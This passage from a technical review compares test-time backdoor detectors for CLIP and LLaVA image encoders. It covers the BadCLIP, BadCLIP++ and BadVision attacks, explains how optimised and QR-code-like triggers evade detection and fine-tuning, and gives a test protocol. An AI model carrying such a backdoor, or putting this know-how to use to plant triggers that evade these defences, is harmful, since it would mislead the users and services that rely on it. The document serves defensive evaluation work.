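Some of the summary figures for Drupe don't match the detailed counts. Huang and colleagues report that the detector accepted 9,860 clean images and wrongly flagged 2,138, which gives a false positive rate of 17.8%, not the stated 19.18%. The counts also give an attack success rate of 8.4% after detection, not the stated 7.59%, and a clean accuracy of 64.1%, not the stated 55.95%.

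The accuracy figures for the other two detectors look wrong as well. Refusing images can't reduce accuracy by more than the share of clean images refused. DeDe refused 20.94% of them, so accuracy should fall from 74.99% to 54.05% at worst, but the reported figure is 44.36%. PatchProcessing's reported accuracy is also too low, by about the same amount.

These errors affect the comparison with purification. Huang and colleagues state that detection lowers clean accuracy more than purification does. The reported clean accuracies on Drupe support this claim, with 61.97% for ZIP and 60.89% for SampDetox against 55.95% for BackdoorIDS. At the recalculated 64.1%, BackdoorIDS does better than both, as it did on BadEncoder.

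### Alternatives to rejection

**Human review.** Checking the 174,000 flagged images in the earlier example would take about 480 hours at ten seconds per image, so human review is practical only with a much lower false positive rate. Reviewers should see the predicted class next to the image so that they notice a wrong label, such as "banana" for a dog, even if they miss a faint trigger.

The user can run a fast detector on every image and a slower one on the images it flags. Suppose BDetCLIP catches 59% of triggered images at a 1% false positive rate, as in the normal calculation, and BackdoorIDS then checks the flagged images with the detection and false positive rates it has against BadEncoder. If the detectors' errors are independent, the combination catches about 56% of triggered images at a 0.17% false positive rate. BDetCLIP alone would catch only about 35% at that rate. The errors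 may well overlap, since both detectors could misclassify the same unusual photos, so the user should measure the combined rate on clean images.

The system can pass a flagged image to a clean encoder from another source, which should classify it correctly because a trigger normally works only on the model that learned it. The two encoders should have different training data, or they may have learned the same backdoor. A false alarm does little harm if the second encoder is about as accurate as the first. An image search engine would also need a second index, because embeddings from different encoders aren't comparable. If the second encoder is just as good and needs no more compute, it would be simpler to use it for every image.

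**Purification.** Purifying every image reduces accuracy because it damages clean images. The user could purify only the flagged ones. If SampDetox works as well on flagged images as on the whole BadEncoder test set, clean accuracy would be about 77%, compared with 66% if the user rejects them. The attack success rate would be about 15%, because some triggers survive purification and the detector misses others. These figures are estimates from the separate results, and Huang and colleagues did not test the combination. Purification also worked far less well on the question-answering models in the previous section.

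*Backdoor as Probe* also corrects suspicious images instead of refusing them. Raising its threshold increases clean accuracy, because fewer clean images go through the correction, but it also lets more adversarial examples succeed.

### Running times

Niu and colleagues timed four detectors on 50,000 ImageNet images, using a machine with eight Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. Huang and colleagues used a single RTX 4090, a newer and faster card. The table gives the time per image for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

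| Detector | Time per image | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | 3.8 ms | eight RTX 3090s |
| SCALE-UP | 11 ms | eight RTX 3090s |
| STRIP | 304 ms | eight RTX 3090s |
| TeCo | 765 ms | eight RTX 3090s |
| DeDe | 113 ms | one RTX 4090 |
| BackdoorIDS | 219 ms | one RTX 4090 |
| PatchProcessing | 932 ms | one RTX 4090 |

Times for different hardware aren't directly comparable. Even if BDetCLIP made perfect use of all eight cards, it would take only about 30 ms on one, so it is still much faster than BackdoorIDS. DeDe's time excludes decoder training.

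BDetCLIP would take about an hour to check a million images on the eight cards, and BackdoorIDS would take about two and a half days on its single card. With the two-stage approach, BackdoorIDS would check only about 10,000 images, which would take 37 minutes.

Detection is much faster on smaller encoders. BackdoorIDS took 31 ms per image on BadEncoder's ResNet-18. On LLaVA-1.5 it took 3.2 seconds, which adds about a third to the model's own 9.9 seconds of processing time per image. On the same model, DeDe added 1 second per image and PatchProcessing added 15 seconds.

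## Testing against triggers optimised to resemble natural features

Most of the results so far come from triggers the attacker chose arbitrarily, such as a square of noise. An attacker can instead optimise a trigger so that the encoder represents it much like the target class. Some detectors that do well on arbitrary triggers do far worse on optimised ones.

### What an optimised trigger achieves

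An encoder does not normally associate a square of noise with bananas, so poisoned training has to create the whole association. Liang and colleagues start from a clean CLIP model and compute a trigger that already brings an image's embedding close to captions about bananas and to real photos of them. Training then only has to strengthen a connection that partly exists, so the model changes little. This makes the backdoor harder to find by examining the model. The backdoor is also harder to remove, because further training on clean banana photos hardly conflicts with it.

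*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to this attack and compares both with older attacks. The table gives some of the paper's results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and "banana" as the target.

| | Ordinary patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success with text prompts | 97.00% | 98.81% | 99.99% |
| Attack success with a classifier trained on image embeddings | 0.19% | 76.00% | 87.43% |
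| Detection success of DECREE, which checks whether an encoder is backdoored | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| Attack success after CleanCLIP fine-tuning | 17.13% | 89.60% | 99.98% |
| Attack success after CleanerCLIP fine-tuning | 38.77% | 1.61% | 96.32% |

The second row is the most informative for test-time detection. The classifier compares images only with other images, and it almost never classifies a photo with an ordinary patch as a banana. The ordinary patch moves the photo's embedding close to that of the text "banana" but not to those of real banana photos. The optimised trigger moves it close to both in about three out of four cases.

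Niu and colleagues knew of no training or fine-tuning method that brought BadCLIP's success rate below 10%. In the last row, CleanerCLIP, a method related to CleanCLIP, does so, but it barely affects the successor. Fine-tuning that works against one optimised trigger may therefore not work against the next.

Passing a flagged image to a second encoder is also less reliable against optimised triggers, because it depends on the trigger working only on the model that learned it. A trigger optimised on a clean CLIP model to resemble bananas may partly fool other clean models too. A second encoder trained on the same poisoned data is even riskier. When Liang, Jing and colleagues prepared poisoned data using only ResNet-50 and then trained a ViT-B/32 model on it, the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 89.26% of the time.

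### Two attacks named BadCLIP

Two papers at the same 2024 conference introduced different attacks under the name BadCLIP. Liang and colleagues' attack is the one described above. Bai, Gao and colleagues introduced the other in *BadCLIP: Trigger-Aware Prompt Learning for Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (2024). It plants the backdoor while users adapt CLIP by tuning its prompts. Bai and colleagues report success rates above 99% in most cases across 11 datasets.

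Two different attacks are called BadCLIP, one by Bai and colleagues and one by Liang and colleagues, so a claim that a detector "detects BadCLIP" is ambiguous. BDetCLIP, which compares descriptive prompts with irrelevant ones, has an AUROC of 0.977 on Bai and colleagues' attack but only 0.694 on Liang and colleagues'. The 0.977 comes from a single model, with "Face" as the target and Caltech-101 as the test set. On the same model, STRIP, which overlays other images, reached 0.987 and SCALE-UP, which brightens the image, reached 0.976, so Bai and colleagues' attack seems fairly easy to detect. From here on, "BadCLIP" means Liang and colleagues' attack.

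### How BadCLIP affects text comparison and image changes

Niu and colleagues tested four detectors on BadCLIP, before and after fine-tuning the backdoored model with CleanCLIP. The first column repeats the detectors' AUROCs for an ordinary patch with the same target, "banana".

| Detector | Ordinary patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | 0.930 | 0.694 | 0.909 |
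| STRIP | 0.772 | 0.794 | 0.732 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.510 |
| TeCo | 0.827 | 0.443 | 0.433 |

BDetCLIP's AUROC falls by 0.236, the largest drop after TeCo's. BDetCLIP relies on the trigger being a meaningless pattern that matches the name of the target class but not descriptions of it. This is no longer true of an optimised trigger. In the invented three-class example used to explain BDetCLIP, the triggered dog photo scored 0.04, below the threshold of 0.08. If the trigger gave the photo the embedding of a real banana, the photo would match descriptions of bananas much better than the irrelevant prompt. Its score might then be 0.12, and the detector would accept it as clean.

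If the scores are normally distributed, BDetCLIP's AUROC of 0.694 against this attack means it would catch only about 5% of triggered images at a 1% false positive rate.

A detector that uses only the embedding of the unaltered image must give the same score to any two images with the same embedding, whatever texts or formula it uses. If a triggered dog photo had exactly the same embedding as a clean photo of a banana, the detector could catch it only by flagging the banana photo as well. BadCLIP doesn't achieve such an exact match, since its success rate falls to 76% when text plays no part, but a better-optimised trigger could come closer.

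STRIP does slightly better on BadCLIP than on the ordinary patch. It requires only that the trigger still works when other images are blended over it, and making a trigger resemble the target class doesn't prevent that. This is a weak reason to choose STRIP, because its AUROC fell below 0.3 for many blended triggers.

TeCo's detection performance drops to slightly below chance on these triggers. TeCo is based on the assumption that a trigger withstands some kinds of damage much better than others, while the features of a clean image all degrade at similar rates. If the encoder treats a trigger as natural features, the trigger may degrade in the same way as those features. This explanation is an inference, because Niu and colleagues don't analyse why TeCo fails.

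*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* tests its detector, Subspace Detection, on seven attacks, including BadCLIP. The detector assumes that a triggered image matches the target caption but not rewordings of it. In BadCLIP, Liang and colleagues optimise the trigger against many natural descriptions of the target, which should weaken that assumption. If the target is "banana", for example, a triggered image with features like those of a real banana should also match "a long yellow fruit".

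The overall average on ImageNet-1K doesn't show whether this happens. The detector's AUROC averages about 0.89 on the four attacks without separate figures, which include BadCLIP. Its AUROC on BadCLIP could be as low as 0.57 if it detected the other three perfectly. Encouragingly, the PaperNotes summary mentions BadCLIP as an attack that a single kind of rewording can expose, though the same rewording may fail on other attacks.

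Detection based on sparse neighbourhoods works better against optimised triggers than one might expect. Huang, Erfani and colleagues rely on triggered images lying far from most other images, but an optimised trigger should place them near real images of the target class, such as bananas. When Liang, Jing and colleagues applied the density-ratio score DAO to poisoned training data, it caught 78% of images with an ordinary patch, 73% with BadCLIP and 68% with BadCLIP++. They give no false positive rate for DAO, so these figures show a modest decline but not how useful the detector is. The decline may be modest because the target class is rare. A random batch of 2,048 images contains few bananas, so an embedding among the bananas can still have distant neighbours.

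### Why fine-tuning might restore the signal

Against BadCLIP, CleanCLIP fine-tuning raised BDetCLIP's AUROC from 0.694 to 0.909, although the attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time after fine-tuning. Niu and colleagues present the combination of CleanCLIP and BDetCLIP as the strongest defence against BadCLIP at the time, but they don't explain why it works.

Liang and colleagues computed the trigger to match how the original encoder represents bananas. Fine-tuning on clean pairs shifts the embeddings of real images and texts, while the trigger pattern stays the same. The triggered image may then no longer resemble a banana in detail, but may still be closer to the "banana" prompt than to any other class prompt. Classification depends only on which prompt is closest, whereas BDetCLIP adds up small differences over 1,000 classes. The backdoor could therefore keep working after the triggered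 image has lost the resemblance that hid it.

The other detectors' results fit this account fairly well. STRIP and SCALE-UP got worse after fine-tuning and TeCo hardly changed, so the improvement seems specific to the comparison with text. If fine-tuning had simply made triggered images more abnormal, we might expect every detector to have improved.

But AUROC also depends on the clean images. BDetCLIP measures each image's position along a direction set by its prompts, and fine-tuning the text encoder changes that direction. Clean images may have moved up along it while triggered ones stayed where they were, which would change AUROC even if the triggered images resembled bananas as much as before. Comparing triggered dog photos with real banana photos before and after fine-tuning would distinguish the two explanations.

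The result also comes from one backdoored model and one target class. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.909 means the detector catches about a third of triggered images at a 1% false positive rate. If it catches successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, about 60% of triggered images would still evade detection and be classified as the target class. This defence requires the model's weights, so a user of an embedding service can't apply it.

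### Results for masking

BackdoorIDS masks more and more of the image and checks whether its embedding changes abruptly. Huang, Li and colleagues tested it on BadCLIP with two image encoders, and on BadVision, an attack on the image encoders of models such as LLaVA. BadVision uses an optimised trigger spread over the whole image, and it makes LLaVA-1.5 describe an airplane that isn't there. The language model is clean, so the backdoor is in the image encoder, where the detectors based on a fixed answer or shifted attention are least likely to find it.

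Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Detector | BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 | BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS | 93.08% / 28.38% | 95.84% / 25.76% | 97.00% / 23.78% |
| DeDe | 70.20% / 25.26% | 55.12% / 27.97% | 7.00% / 29.68% |
| PatchProcessing | 63.11% / 31.84% | 82.97% / 26.78% | 41.00% / 27.54% |

BackdoorIDS catches far more triggered images than the other detectors in all three tests. It has the lowest false positive rate in two of them, but DeDe's is slightly lower on ResNet-50. DeDe, which rebuilds the image from its embedding, does worse than chance on BadVision, flagging clean images four times as often as triggered ones. Huang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reconstructing complex images, so the failure may be due more to the decoder than to the trigger.

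Even so, BackdoorIDS wrongly flags about a quarter of clean images. In the ViT-B/32 test, a flag raises the odds that an image contains a trigger by a factor of only 3.7. The coarser 8 × 8 grid described earlier increases that factor to about 13, which makes it a better grid to test first than the default when deploying BackdoorIDS on CLIP.

The table below shows how well each attack still works when the system either rejects every flagged image or purifies every image with a diffusion model. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean images.

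| Defence | BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | BadCLIP, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.61% / 57.48% | 99.99% / 61.39% |
| BackdoorIDS | 6.92% / 42.49% | 4.12% / 46.92% |
| DeDe | 36.68% / 42.32% | 44.84% / 44.46% |
| PatchProcessing | 38.22% / 38.97% | 16.44% / 45.69% |
| SampDetox | 32.18% / 48.98% | 46.57% / 49.34% |
| ZIP | 48.26% / 45.22% | 54.68% / 47.54% |

Purification is much weaker against these triggers than against plain white squares, where SampDetox and ZIP left attack success rates of 11% and 16%. Of these defences, only BackdoorIDS brings the rate below 10%, but it lowers accuracy by about 15 percentage points. DeDe's attack success rate of 36.68% after detection on ResNet-50 looks wrong, because the attack can't succeed on more images than the detector missed, which was only 29.8% of triggered images.

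These tests also favour masking because the BadCLIP trigger is large enough to span several tiles. It is a 32 × 32 pixel patch in the centre of a 224 × 224 image. Four whole tiles cover about 77% of it, and the chance that all four stay visible when three quarters of the tiles are masked is only 0.4%. BadCLIP++ uses 16 × 16 patches. If such a patch lies almost entirely within one tile, the chance that the tile stays visible is about a quarter.

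BackdoorIDS detected 97 of the 100 images with BadVision triggers. With so few images, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

### Why masking can work where text comparison fails

BDetCLIP and Subspace Detection both use the position of the unmasked image's embedding, which an optimised trigger disguises. BackdoorIDS instead measures how the embedding changes as parts of the image are masked. However closely the embedding of a triggered dog photo resembles that of a banana at first, it has to move away once the mask disables the trigger, because the rest of the image still shows a dog. A photo that is mostly of a banana has no second subject for its embedding to move towards.

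Optimising the trigger may even make detection easier. The more a trigger dominates the embedding, the less the embedding moves during the first few masks. The detector's radius is then smaller, and the later jump stands out more.

The signal depends on the trigger failing abruptly. If the trigger's influence faded gradually as more of the image was masked, the embedding would drift from banana to dog without a clear break. Neither BadCLIP nor BadVision was designed to behave that way, so the good results show that masking can detect triggers that resemble the target class, but not that it can detect every optimised trigger.

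Image compression is a known weak point, and the breakdown below JPEG quality 40 mentioned earlier was on BadCLIP with ViT-B/32. How much this matters depends on whether the trigger still works at that quality. On the small BadEncoder model, BackdoorIDS missed slightly more triggered images at quality 20, but the attack success rate didn't rise because the trigger had stopped working on them. Huang, Li and colleagues don't describe the same pattern for BadCLIP.

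Some evidence suggests that an optimised trigger can survive disturbances such as noise and compression. When Liang, Jing and colleagues tested BadCLIP++ as a hidden watermark for proving ownership of a model, such disturbances lowered its detection rate only from 98.54% to 98.25%. The researchers used a different trigger and may have compressed the images less heavily. But the sender chooses how to compress an uploaded image, so a service that relies on BackdoorIDS should measure detection at low quality settings, or refuse files below the lowest quality it has tested.

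### Why the published figures don't give a ranking

For BadCLIP on ResNet-50, BDetCLIP's AUROC of 0.694 covers all thresholds, while BackdoorIDS's true positive rate of 93.08% comes from a single setting with 28.38% false positives. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

If scores are normally distributed, BDetCLIP's AUROC of 0.694 corresponds to catching roughly 56% of triggered images at a 28.38% false positive rate, well short of BackdoorIDS's 93%. BackdoorIDS is therefore plausibly better against this attack, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two groups each backdoored their own models and may have used triggers of different sizes. A larger patch is easier for a mask to reach, but how it affects BDetCLIP is unknown.

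Subspace Detection uses a third set of backdoored models and reports an average over seven attacks. BackdoorIDS was compared with DeDe and PatchProcessing but not with either text-based detector. Ranking the detectors would require running them all on the same triggered images and encoders, with each threshold set to give the same false positive rate.

### Triggers that look like everyday objects

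An optimised trigger resembles the target class in the encoder's embedding space but may still look to a person like an odd patch of coloured pixels. BadCLIP++ makes the trigger look like a QR code instead. QR codes are common on posters and packaging, so a reviewer has little reason to suspect one in a photo.

An object-like trigger can also work in the physical world. Liang, Jing and colleagues tested patch triggers in physical scenes, where printing, camera angle and partial obstruction all interfere. BadCLIP++ succeeded 65.03% of the time, compared with 17.86% for an ordinary patch. The earlier BadCLIP never succeeded in these tests, although it worked 98.81% of the time when pasted in digitally. Resemblance in embedding space therefore doesn't guarantee that a trigger will work when photographed.

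The same paper tests STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo, BDetCLIP and DeDe. Their ROC curves for BadCLIP++ lie close to the diagonal, so they do little better than chance. The five do not include BackdoorIDS or Subspace Detection. The paper's broader claims also warrant some caution, because its abstract reports an attack success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences, while its own results include 96.32% after CleanerCLIP and 0.37% after SafeCLIP, a training method that also reduces clean accuracy to about 15%.

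Triggers that look like everyday objects can also lead to false positives. A detector that flags every image with a QR code would catch all the BadCLIP++ triggers but be useless to a shop that sorts photos of packaged goods. Ordinary test sets such as ImageNet may contain too few QR codes to reveal these false positives. Accidental backdoors, like the birthday-cake pattern in CC3M, pose the same problem because the trigger comes from the kind of picture that users send.

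### When the attacker knows the detector

Liang and colleagues designed BadCLIP to evade checks on the model and to survive fine-tuning, not to evade test-time detectors, so BDetCLIP's poor result is a side effect. An attacker who targeted BDetCLIP could probably make it perform even worse, but Niu and colleagues didn't test this. Huang, Li and colleagues didn't test BackdoorIDS against an informed attacker either.

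Earlier sections described attempts to evade SCALE-UP, TeCo and InertiaGuard on kinds of model other than CLIP. All of them weakened detection in at least some tests, and nothing suggests that CLIP detectors would be an exception.

### A test protocol

Testing whether a detector will work requires backdoored models. A user with access only to an embedding service can use a public CLIP model with a similar architecture as a stand-in, then check the false positive rate on the real service.

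1. **Prepare several models.** Use the same type of image encoder as the deployed system, because PatchProcessing caught 83% of BadCLIP images on ViT-B/32 and 63% on ResNet-50. Plant backdoors for at least three target classes, since BDetCLIP's results varied with the target. Include a weak backdoor with a low poisoning rate, and keep an untouched copy of the encoder as a control.
2. **Choose triggers that break different assumptions.** A reasonable minimum is an ordinary patch, a blended trigger, noise that differs from image to image, an optimised patch, an optimised trigger spread over the whole image, and an object-like trigger. Test patches at both 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels and in several positions. If the system receives camera photos, photograph some printed triggers as well.
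3. **Process the images as the real system does.** Apply the same resizing and compression, then repeat the test at several lower JPEG qualities, including some below 40.
4. **Add clean images that resemble triggered ones.** Ordinary test photos are too easy. The table below lists some harder ones.
5. **Fix the false positive rate before counting detections.** Set the threshold on separate clean images, at 1% and at 0.1%, and record the true positive rate at each. For BackdoorIDS, this means adjusting the scale factor and the grid. Use the same settings for every trigger, because a user won't know which one to expect.
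6. **Count the attacks that get through.** For each trigger, report the share of triggered images that the detector misses *and* the model assigns to the target class. A missed image with a dead trigger does no harm. With 1,000 triggered images, a detection rate near 90% is accurate to about two percentage points, compared with about six for 100 images.

| Clean images | What they test |
|---|---|
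| Real photos of the target class | Whether the detector can tell an optimised trigger from what it imitates |
| A dog next to a small banana | Whether masking causes a false alarm when it covers one of two subjects |
| A small object on a plain background | Whether an ordinary subject makes the embedding jump |
| Ordinary QR codes, stickers and logos | Whether the detector reacts to the kind of object instead of the backdoor |
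| Photos with a random patch of the trigger's size | Whether any pasted square is enough to raise an alarm |

If the detector flags images with an ordinary trigger just as often on a clean encoder as on the backdoored one, it is reacting to their appearance and not to the backdoor. With an optimised trigger, the user should first check how often the clean encoder assigns the triggered images to the target class. A high rate means that the trigger also works as an adversarial example, so replacing the backdoored encoder with a clean one wouldn't fully solve the problem.

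Evaluations should report the results for each trigger separately. A detector that catches 95% of five kinds of trigger and 5% of the sixth averages 80%, but an attacker who knows this will use the sixth. If possible, someone who knows exactly how the detector works, but didn't choose its settings, should also try to find a trigger that it misses. Users can then compare detectors by their lowest detection rate at the same false positive rate.
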